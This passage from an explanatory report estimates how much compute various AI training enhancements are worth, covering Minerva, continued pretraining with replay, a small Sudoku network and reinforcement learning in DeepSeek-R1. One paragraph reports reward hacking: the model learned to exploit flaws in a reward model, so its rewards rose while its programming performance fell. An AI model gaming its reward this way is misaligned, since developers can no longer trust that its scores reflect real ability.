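|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 33.0% | 56.5% | 58.8% | About 1.2 |
| MMLU science | 39.1% | 58.7% | 63.9% | Under 2 |
| MATH | 4.4% | 8.8% | 33.6% | About 125 |
| MIT courses | 5.9% | 7.1% | 17.6% | About 73,000 |

The last figure is almost meaningless because the larger PaLM beat the smaller one by only 1.2 points on the MIT problems, or about three problems out of 272. If the larger model had solved three more, the gain would have been about 200, and if it had solved three fewer, there would have been almost no trend to extend. A huge gain can therefore mean that the enhancement worked very well or that scaling hardly worked, and the ratio alone doesn't show which. The enhancement added 10.5 points on the MIT problems, much less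 than the 24.8 it added on MATH.

The problem also occurs outside Minerva. Using PaLM, Davidson and colleagues first estimated the gain from prompting a model to write out its reasoning at over 9 on several tests. They then repeated the estimate with different models and eight other tests, and on seven of them the gain was between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, a set of algebra questions, the formula gave 0.05, which would mean the method did serious harm, even though it raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. The figure was so low because, without this prompting, the larger model had scored worse than the smaller one, so the trend pointed downwards.

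Epoch AI found similar variation in newer models. Its researchers fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and estimated that training models to reason at length improved science and mathematics scores about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute, with a plausible range of 1 to 100 times. It brought little or no improvement on some other tasks, such as writing and guessing where a photo was taken. The estimates also include the benefit of longer answers. By comparing versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, the researchers attributed roughly half the gain to training and half to extra computation during answering.

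The gain also depends on the size of the model that receives the enhancement, which is why *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines it as a function of compute rather than a single number. A gain that shrank steadily as base models grew would weaken the argument's first premise. On MATH, whether it shrinks depends on the assumed curve:

| Minerva model | Log-odds | Krajewski and colleagues' formula | Straight line |
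|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | About 300 | About 400 | About 900 |
| 62 billion parameters | About 470 | About 2,000 | About 87,000 |
| 540 billion parameters | About 125 | About 980 | About 190,000 |

The gain rises with every increase in model size under a straight line, but rises and then falls under the other two curves. The fall is also hard to interpret, because the largest model had the shortest mathematics training. We can't tell from these scores whether domain training becomes less valuable as base models grow.

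Measuring the compute saved, instead of the extra compute needed, avoids most of the guesswork. Davidson and colleagues mention this as an equally valid definition, and it gives a different number whenever the gain varies with scale. With Minerva's mathematics data, a developer needed less than one fifty-fifth of the compute to match the large PaLM's 8.8 percent on MATH. That figure comes from comparing two existing models, so it needs no assumption about the curve.

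### What the extra compute would also have bought

Both definitions measure a gain on a single test. The smallest Minerva beat the large PaLM on MATH, but it scored 16.2 percent against PaLM's 56.5 on GSM8k, a set of middle-school word problems, and 35.6 percent against 58.7 on MMLU science. "Worth 67 times the compute" therefore applies only to MATH and doesn't mean that the two models were equally good at mathematics in general, let alone at translation or programming.

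Davidson and colleagues warn that more pretraining tends to help with many tasks at once, so the comparison is fair only if the developer wants just the one ability. If the developer wants a general model, the gain overstates what domain training can replace, and the right comparison is with the cost of similar gains in every other domain that extra pretraining would have improved.

### A tiny model for one kind of puzzle

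*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes an extreme case, a small network that repeatedly revises its own answer to a puzzle. The Sudoku version had 5 million parameters and trained on 1,000 difficult puzzles, each with 1,000 variations made by shuffling it without breaking the rules. Training took less than 36 hours on one graphics card. The network solved 87.4 percent of about 423,000 new puzzles. DeepSeek's R1, a general model with 671 billion parameters, solved none, and neither did Claude 3.7 or OpenAI's o3-mini.

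Any lower bound on this gain is enormous. But C′ has no definite value, because the general models all score zero, which leaves no trend to extend. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) describes the test as resistant to increases in parameters, because every large reasoning model in its comparison scored zero. Those models dated from around early 2025 and worked without tools. An ordinary Sudoku-solving program can also solve these puzzles with no training, so by this measure its gain would also be unlimited.

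The skill was very narrow. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the same network that accepts grids of different sizes. It solved 71.9 percent of the standard nine-by-nine puzzles but none of the 288 four-by-four puzzles, which are much easier. It couldn't attempt larger grids because it had no way to represent numbers above nine. GPT OSS 20B, a general-purpose model, solved every four-by-four puzzle and about 22 percent of a small sample of the nine-by-nine ones.

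Freinschlag and colleagues fixed the failure on small grids by redesigning the network rather than adding compute. The new version treats all digits as interchangeable, as the rules of Sudoku do. It has only 2 million parameters and was trained only on nine-by-nine puzzles, but it solved 93.7 percent of those and 95.5 percent of four-by-four puzzles. It still solved no sixteen-by-sixteen puzzle completely, though it filled in about half of the empty squares correctly.

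## Continued pretraining on domain text

The Sudoku network learned a single skill from scratch. Developers who want a specialist language model usually continue pretraining a general one instead, as Google did with Minerva. Other groups used the same method for open mathematics models, including Llemma in 2023 and DeepSeekMath in 2024. Both started from models already trained heavily on code.

One of the strongest early results came from programming. Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, describe how Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code to produce Code Llama, which matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on programming tests. Both versions of Llama 2 had trained on 2 trillion tokens, so by the six-times rule Code Llama's total training compute was about one-eighth of the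 larger model's.

That run was long, equal to a quarter of the base model's pretraining, but recent runs can be far shorter. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued training a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model on 12.4 billion tokens of legal text. The model's pretraining had covered about 20 trillion tokens, so the legal run added less than 0.1 percent to its training compute.

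### How developers build a domain run

The developer first has to find the right text, because web collections aren't sorted by subject. Malaquias Junior and colleagues wanted legal, medical and accounting pages from 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web text. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate a small sample of pages for relevance from 0 to 5, then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings and ran it over the whole collection. Keeping only the legal pages that scored above 3 left 8.4 billion tokens. To get as many medical and accounting tokens, they had to lower the threshold to 1.4 for medicine and 1.0 for accounting, so much of that text was only loosely related to its subject.

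During continued pretraining, developers usually mix in some general text similar to the model's original pretraining data, which researchers call replay. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, used 5 percent replay when moving a model from one English collection to another, and 25 percent when moving it from English to German. With a suitable training schedule, the updated models did about as well on average as models retrained from scratch on all the data. DeepSeek used 30 percent when it trained DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion more tokens to improve the model's programming ability. Outside developers often have to guess which text to replay, because many companies that release a model keep its pretraining data private.

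The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of pretraining so that the parameters converge. If they resumed training at that low rate, the model would adapt poorly to the new text, so Ibrahim and colleagues recommend raising the rate again and then lowering it during the domain run. A higher peak rate helps the model learn the domain but makes it forget more of what it learned earlier.

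Another option is to resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from before the final lowering of the learning rate. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that in models with 150 million parameters, two separate schedules needed 2.8 to 9.9 times as much domain text as one continuous schedule to reach the same loss. Outside developers are at a disadvantage without these earlier checkpoints, so Kotha and Liang ask model developers to publish them.

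After the run, the developer can also merge the new model with the old one by averaging their parameters:

merged model = (1 − λ) × base model + λ × domain model

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and merging needs no further training.

### What the model forgets

A language model uses the same parameters for every subject. Training on legal text adjusts them to improve predictions of legal text, and without replay of earlier training data, nothing corrects adjustments that make predictions of other text worse.

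Thede and colleagues give an approximation for the damage. At the end of pretraining, the model is close to a low point of the loss on general text, where the slope is nearly zero. If domain training then shifts the parameters by Δ, the loss on general text rises by about

½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each change. The damage grows with the square of the distance, so half the shift does about a quarter of the harm.

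The table gives the results for the 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model. Every trained version was trained on 12.4 billion tokens in total, so adding replay data meant using less legal text. The last column shows the average drop in accuracy across tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and other languages.

| Version | Loss on legal text | Rise in loss on general text | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
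| Base model | 1.492 | – | – |
| No replay | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 points |
| 10% replay | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 points |
| 20% replay | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 points |
| 50% replay | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 points |
| Merged, λ = 0.8 | 0.970 | 0.390 | 6.4 points |
| Merged, λ = 0.4 | 1.100 | 0.135 | 0.5 points |

The first 10 percent of replay removed over three-quarters of the rise in general loss, and the model still predicted legal text about as well as it did without replay. Accuracy recovered less than loss did and was still down 3.6 points with 50 percent replay. Thede and colleagues ran each version only once, so the smallest differences in the table mean little. A single source supplied about 82 percent of the legal text, so some of the fall in legal loss may come from learning that source's style.

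Merging works because the damage to general text grows roughly with the square of the merging weight λ. At λ = 0.4, the merged model kept 75 percent of the improvement on legal text but only 24 percent of the damage to general text, compared with the 16 percent predicted by the approximation. In other settings, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting.

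Heavy replay takes more compute because the model needs a longer run to get through the same domain text. When Thede and colleagues trained the Nvidia model on German with 65 percent replay, its loss on German text was 1.872, compared with 1.793 without replay. Doubling the length of the replay run lowered the loss to 1.808. Heavy replay therefore roughly doubled the compute needed, though the original run used very little.

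A more selective approach is to replay only general text on which the model has become worse. In the method Thede and colleagues propose, the current model processes a pool of candidate passages before each training step, then trains on those general passages and on the domain passages with the most left to learn. On legal text, this matched the loss of the version with 10 percent replay and cut the rise in general loss by another 43 percent. The model has to process two passages for each one it trains on, which adds about two-thirds to the compute of the run by the usual count of operations. However, a smaller model can select the passages, and those selected by a 4-billion-parameter model also worked well for a 35-billion-parameter one.

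Average accuracy can hide forgetting because new correct answers offset lost ones. Harmon and colleagues therefore counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, and corrected for lucky guesses. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba made by continuing the pretraining of its general models. The losses were low to moderate (moderate means 10 to 20 percent of questions), and larger models lost less. Some of the knowledge remained but was harder to elicit. For example, a coding model might answer a question about a US president with code. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced this problem.

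### How much domain text pretraining is worth

A model that has never seen legal text still learns it faster if it already knows the language. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this head start in units of domain data. They pretrained models on ordinary text, trained them further on the programming language Python, and compared them with models of the same size that trained on Python alone. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the additional Python that the second kind of model would have needed to reach the same loss. When Python was scarce, it followed a power law:

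D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_F is the amount of Python in the further training, in characters, and N is the number of parameters. The fitted values were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 140 million characters

Pretraining was therefore equivalent to about 475 times the Python data the model trained on. The measured curves give a figure closer to 1,000, so the formula is only approximate.

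Because α is so small, ten times as much Python raises D_T by only about 50%. A model ten times larger raises it 2.4 times, about as much as a hundred times more Python would. A developer with little domain text may therefore gain more from a larger base model than from collecting ten times as much text. This fits the MATH results, where Minerva gained more from size than PaLM did.

When the base model has already been trained on material close to the domain, pretraining is worth more, but each further batch of domain text adds less. Hernandez and colleagues pretrained other models on an equal mix of text and programming languages other than Python, and found a k of 210,000 and an α of 0.096. In the same example, the pretraining is worth about 540 million characters, nearly four times as much as before, but ten times as much Python now raises D_T by only 25 percent.

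When Python was plentiful, pretraining stopped helping and could even hurt. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models of about a million parameters did better if they trained on Python from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that pretraining leaves the parameters in a state from which they adapt poorly. They didn't try to fix it with different training settings, and they note that large models might behave differently.

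*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula, in which the loss depends on the amount of pretraining p and the amount of domain data f:

L = E + (G + A / p^α) / f^β

More pretraining shrinks the term with A towards zero but leaves G unchanged, so only domain data can reduce the remaining loss. In this respect, G resembles the extra loss on unfamiliar kinds of text that Kaplan and colleagues found did not shrink as their models grew. If G is large for a field, general scaling is a poor substitute for domain text.

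### Choosing the mixture

Testing every possible share of replay would be expensive. Que, Liu and colleagues, in *D-CPT Law*, extended the Chinchilla formula so that a developer can predict the best share from small runs. (The name is short for domain-specific continual pre-training.) With N parameters and D tokens of further training, the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B × r^η / D^β + C / (r + ε)^γ

The developer fits this formula twice. In the first fit, L is the loss on domain text and r is the share of domain text in the mix. In the second, both refer to general text. The last term shrinks as r rises, and the small constant ε keeps it finite when r is zero. The factor r^η in the third term makes additional tokens reduce the loss more when r is higher.

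Que and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, using nine mixtures in each of six domains. In one test, they looked for the mixture that would minimize loss on chemistry text while raising loss on general text by no more than 3 percent. For a 1.8-billion-parameter model and 10 billion tokens, the formula gave a mixture with 92.4 percent chemistry text. Training on that mixture raised the general loss by 2.9 percent. Training on chemistry text alone would have lowered the chemistry loss by another 0.4 percent but raised the general loss by 21 percent.

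A second test covered the more common case in which domain text is limited. With 5 billion tokens of music in text notation, the formula predicted that the best mix would be 73.2 percent music and the rest general text, for a total of 6.8 billion tokens. Of the ten mixtures that Que and colleagues tried, this one had the lowest loss on music. A mixture with only 20 percent music did worse, although it used nearly four times the compute. The losses differed by less than 3 percent and rose and fell between neighbouring mixtures, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

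A new domain normally needs its own set of small runs. Que and colleagues also predicted the curve from the first steps of training in the new domain, using about 1 percent of the usual compute. These predictions still explained 86 percent of the variation in loss for domains they left out of the fit.

### Domain text and general text at equal compute

These formulas predict loss, but they don't show whether domain text is a better use of compute than general text. Malaquias Junior and colleagues tested this directly. They continued the pretraining of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, for 58.7 billion tokens per model. They trained the general models on one pass through the unfiltered Portuguese collection, and the specialists on seven passes through 8.4 billion tokens of legal, medical or accounting text.

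The tests were Brazilian professional exams from 2023 and 2024, which are newer than the web pages. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The specialised models did better at every size and in all three fields. The researchers had expected specialisation to matter less in larger models, which have room for both general and specialised knowledge. But as the models grew, the gap stayed about the same on the bar exam and seemed to widen in medicine and accounting.

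The general models did better on Portuguese exams in other subjects, which suggests that the subject of the text mattered. A filter for legal pages could also improve the quality of the text by removing junk, but better quality alone would probably have helped on the other exams too.

The legal specialists also reached their best scores sooner. The smallest general model needed 1.6 times as much further training as its specialist counterpart to reach its own best score, and the largest needed 4.3 times as much. These ratios leave out the base model's pretraining, and the general models never matched the specialists' scores within the budget, so the ratios aren't compute-equivalent gains of the kind estimated for Minerva.

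The rise from 1.6 to 4.3 comes entirely from the specialist models, since the general models peaked after about 54 billion tokens at both sizes. The smallest legal model kept improving for four passes through its text, while the largest peaked after one and a half. Larger models may learn the material faster, as the researchers conclude, but they may also start memorising repeated text sooner. In that case, a large model would need more legal text to keep improving, and the web collection had no more at that quality.

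Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, had more control over their models' earlier training data because they trained over a hundred models from scratch. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of educational web pages, continued with mathematics text, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 worked problems. Without the mathematics text, it solved 6.0 percent of a corrected version of the GSM8k word problems. With 50 billion tokens of mathematics it solved 19.3 percent, and with 42 billion of mathematics and 8 billion of replay it solved 21.0 percent. A smaller share of replay gave 16.2 percent, and a larger share gave 15.2 percent. These scores are too irregular to show which share is best, but every version with mathematics text clearly beat the one without.

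The model without mathematics text was also trained on 50 billion fewer tokens, but other runs suggest that this made little difference. When Qi and colleagues increased general pretraining from 80 to 320 billion tokens and kept the mathematics stage the same, average accuracy on two mathematics tests rose from 12.1 to 14.1 percent. Increasing the mathematics text from 2 to 32 billion tokens raised accuracy from about 5 to 12 percent. The extra mathematics text therefore added over three times as many points as the extra general text, with one-eighth as many tokens.

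A larger model helped more than longer pretraining. After 160 billion tokens of pretraining and the same mathematics stage, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 22.0 percent and the 1-billion-parameter model scored 12.8 percent. With only 80 billion tokens of pretraining, the larger model had no advantage.

### When a modest run pays

A modest run of continued pretraining helps most when the base model has seen little of the domain and the developer has plenty of good text. Both conditions held for Portuguese legal pages and for mathematics in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Even then, their models' accuracy stopped improving after about 32 billion tokens of mathematics.

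In a narrow field, the limit can come much sooner. Ponnock (2025), in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, trained Meta's Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 400 million tokens of company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Each run took less than ten hours on one graphics card. Loss on filings fell mostly in the first 200 million tokens and began to flatten after about 250 million, probably because filings repeat the same structure and terms. Loss on Wikipedia text hardly changed, so a short run on text close to ordinary English may need no replay. Ponnock measured only loss, and the improvement was modest, so it is unclear whether the models became more useful to a financial analyst.

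If the domain text is very scarce, the model must read it many times and soon starts to memorise it. Replay, which mixes in general text, helps here too. Kotha and Liang gave their small models only 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions out of 4 billion tokens in total. Replay is meant to preserve what the model already knows, but it also improved performance in the new domain, by as much as having up to 1.87 times as much domain text would. It also helped a model of practical size, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. When they trained it on 200 million tokens of Basque, replay raised its accuracy on Basque questions by 2 percent.

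Adding replay and moving some of the domain text into pretraining helped more than replay alone in two of the three domains. Kotha and Liang compared both approaches with a recipe that saved all the domain text for the end and used no replay. With replay alone, the domain text was worth 1.5 times as much text under that recipe for code, 1.9 times for mathematics and 2.1 times for instructions. With some of the text also moved into pretraining, the best figures were 1.5, 2.5 and 4.8. A likely reason is that a model can see a passage many more times before memorising it if a lot of other text comes in between.

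Only a developer who controls pretraining can add domain text at that stage. Everyone else can train an existing model further on domain text, which takes less compute than pretraining a new one. But as large developers add more fields to their pretraining mix, models gain less from a later run on those fields. In Kotha and Liang's experiments with code, replaying general pretraining data in the later run stopped helping once three-quarters of the domain text had gone into the first stage. Hernandez and colleagues' formula is consistent with this, since models that had already seen other programming languages gained about half as much from additional Python as models that had not.

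## Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Continued pretraining helps less once the developer runs out of good domain text. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks avoids this problem because the model writes its own training material, and the developer supplies only questions and a way to check the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to raise a model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, with under 4 percent of the compute used for pretraining. This is one of the strongest examples of a large gain from little compute. But developers now spend far more on this kind of training, and researchers disagree about whether it adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

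### One round of training

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first of two reasoning models it built on its V3 base model. At each training step, the model answers 32 questions 16 times each. An automatic check rewards each attempt with 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

How strongly training reinforces or discourages an attempt depends on how it did compared with the other attempts at the same question. This relative score is called the advantage:

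advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the four correct attempts and lowers it for every token in the other twelve, in proportion to these advantages. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a correct attempt has more influence when correct attempts are rare.

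DeepSeek also rewarded the model for laying out its answer in the required format, which this example leaves out. To keep training stable, the method limits how much a single update can change the probability of any token. It also penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The reward didn't depend on how the model reasoned, but the model's answers grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

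If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model solves a question once in 100 tries, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15 percent chance of including at least one success. If it solves the question once in 10,000 tries, the chance is 0.16 percent. Training can therefore only start from problems that the base model already solves sometimes.

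### What DeepSeek-R1 gained and what it cost

The competition was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which is for strong high-school students. R1-Zero scored 77.9 percent with single answers and 86.7 percent with voting over 16 answers. The second model, R1, went through further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, partly to make its reasoning readable. The table compares R1 with V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, which has the same base.

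| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% |

The gains were largest in mathematics and short programming problems, where a program can check an answer quickly. Checking a repair to real software takes much longer, so the team did little reinforcement learning on such repairs. They used a second model to reward helpfulness in general conversation. In one such run, the rewards kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, because the model had learned to exploit flaws in how the second model scored its answers. They therefore kept this part of the training short.

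The published figures are 101,000 hours on Nvidia H800 graphics cards for R1-Zero, 5,000 for the fine-tuning examples and 41,000 for R1. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the total comes to $294,000. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the R1-Zero run at 3.75 percent of the compute for pretraining. That implies about 2.7 million hours of pretraining, which at the same price would cost 18 times as much as the three steps combined.

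The share is probably even smaller when measured in arithmetic operations. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, because generating text uses them less efficiently. DeepSeek's figures also imply a rough upper limit of 2.4 percent of V3's pretraining compute. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the six-times rule. R1-Zero's training would have taken only about 8 × 10²² FLOP even if every attempt had run to the maximum length.

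The $294,000 leaves out the cost of the base model and of trial runs on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model. Guo and colleagues note that the base model's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. They credit this exposure for the base model's ability to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones.

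### Measuring what a model can do in many attempts

If the base model could already produce the solutions, it's unclear what the training added. Researchers have tried to settle this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 is closer to a measure of what the model can do at all.

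Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. On a test with two problems, for example, a base model might solve the first 30 percent of the time and the second 2 percent of the time, which gives a pass@1 of 16 percent and a pass@256 of over 99 percent. If the trained model solves the first problem 90 percent of the time and never solves the second, pass@1 nearly triples to 45 percent, but pass@256 falls to 50 percent.

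*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, in mathematics, programming and questions about images, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

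A model with hundreds of attempts can guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest word problems in GSM8k. Of the 25 problems that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing hardly ever produces code that passes every test. On AIME, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

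### Evidence that training can add something

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. ProRL, another 2025 study, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the trained model found solution strategies beyond those of the base model and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks.

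*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that each side is right about different problems. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, especially on mathematics tests, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle the base model rarely solved, the Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. The choice of training problems also mattered, since adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on one programming test.

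Cheng and colleagues also compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used an approach that was missing from the base model's 16 attempts. The base model might have used those approaches if given more attempts, so they weren't necessarily new. Cheng and colleagues prove that training can widen coverage at a given number of attempts simply by making rare but valid approaches more common.

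*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a more direct test. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the technical name for this kind of training.) During training, the researchers retested problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, though the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. Chance may explain part of the gain. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average will fail all 256 attempts about 77 percent of the time, and would then have a 23 percent chance of solving it in a second round of 256 attempts without any training. Training only on the hardest group of problems also raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks, which chance explains less easily.

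*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that makes the disagreement look less fundamental. The chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. For example, a model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time will complete a 50-step solution about once in 55 million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises that rate to 95 percent, the model will succeed about once in 13 attempts. The base model could already do each individual step, but it would not have produced the whole solution in any realistic number of attempts, so the trained model has a new ability for anyone who needs the problem solved.

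*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also provides some evidence from inside the models. It examined features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to particular kinds of reasoning. Training mostly strengthened features that the base model already had. Another 13 features had no measurable link to reasoning in the first few checkpoints but a clear one by the end. It is unclear how much of the improvement depends on those 13.

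Whether the ability is new often doesn't matter for replacing compute. A user who asks one question gets one answer, and a base model that is right once in 200 tries is useless to someone who can't tell which try is right. A programmer with automatic tests can still use such a model by running the tests to find the one working program. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that repeated attempts are valuable on the problems a model solves only occasionally, so a model that can no longer solve them becomes less useful for search even when its pass@1 improves.

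The dispute matters more for how long the gains can continue. If training mostly concentrates a model on solutions it could already find, the gains will shrink as pass@1 approaches the base model's limit, and further progress will need better base models. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, that limit was still far off. The trained models' pass@1 was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256.

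*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied how to divide training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, using chess models of 20 to 680 million parameters tested on chess puzzles. When the models had one attempt at each puzzle, the best share for reinforcement learning grew with total compute. With 16 attempts, reinforcement learning helped less, and spending more of the compute on pretraining often worked better. The models were tiny and chess is a narrow domain, but the results fit the idea that pretraining widens the range of solutions a model can produce and reinforcement learning makes it choose among them more reliably.

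### Longer answers move part of the cost to use

Reasoning models perform better partly because they write much longer answers, which take more computation to generate. Epoch AI estimated that the longer answers account for about half of the improvement in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The philosopher Toby Ord revised this estimate in October 2025 because, even with extended reasoning turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as much as the model it was presumably built on, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

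Ord plotted the reasoning model's score against the length of its answers and read off what it would score at the base model's length. The difference between that score and the base model's is the gain from better answers at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
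| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The gains in both columns depend on the training, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of a long answer. The split therefore doesn't mean that the base model could have made the same gains by writing more. But the gains in the second column cost money every time someone uses the model. On the MATH problems, the longest answers were up to 30 times as long as the base model's and cost about 30 times as much.

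At a large scale, this can outweigh the compute saved in training. A 10,000-token answer from a model of R1's size takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, by the usual count of two operations per active parameter per token. About 4.4 billion such answers would use as much compute as V3's entire pretraining run. A service that gave 100 million of them a day would reach that total in about six weeks.

Ord also estimated that developers need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much computation when the model is used. Epoch AI replied that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the high requirement may be temporary because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. This reply is convincing for a fixed task but less reassuring for a developer at the frontier, where each new level of ability is expensive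 at first.

Tillman (2026) notes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving when given far more computation per task than they ever used in training. If so, a developer can train a model on fairly short attempts and still benefit from very long ones in use, though users still pay for the extra length.

### How returns flatten

Khatri and colleagues carried out the largest open study of how reinforcement learning scales, using more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 graphics cards. They found that the share of problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve as the reinforcement learning compute C grows:

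R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one of their fits, B was about 2. At that value, a run achieves 90 percent of the possible gain with three times C_mid and 99 percent with ten times C_mid, so compute beyond that adds almost nothing to the score.

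The researchers used a recipe they call ScaleRL to train a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the second half closely followed the prediction. In their comparison of recipes, the estimated ceiling was 61 percent on problems held out from training. However, Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of such predictions varied with the training problems and the test.

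The ceiling is specific to one model, set of problems and recipe, and developers can raise it. For an earlier recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Longer answers and larger batches of questions also raised it, though they slowed progress at first. Many other popular techniques changed only how quickly the model approached it.

Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters and many more in total, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer with a good base model therefore needs less reinforcement learning, and longer training can't fully make up for a weak one. With Minerva, too, mathematics training did more for larger models.

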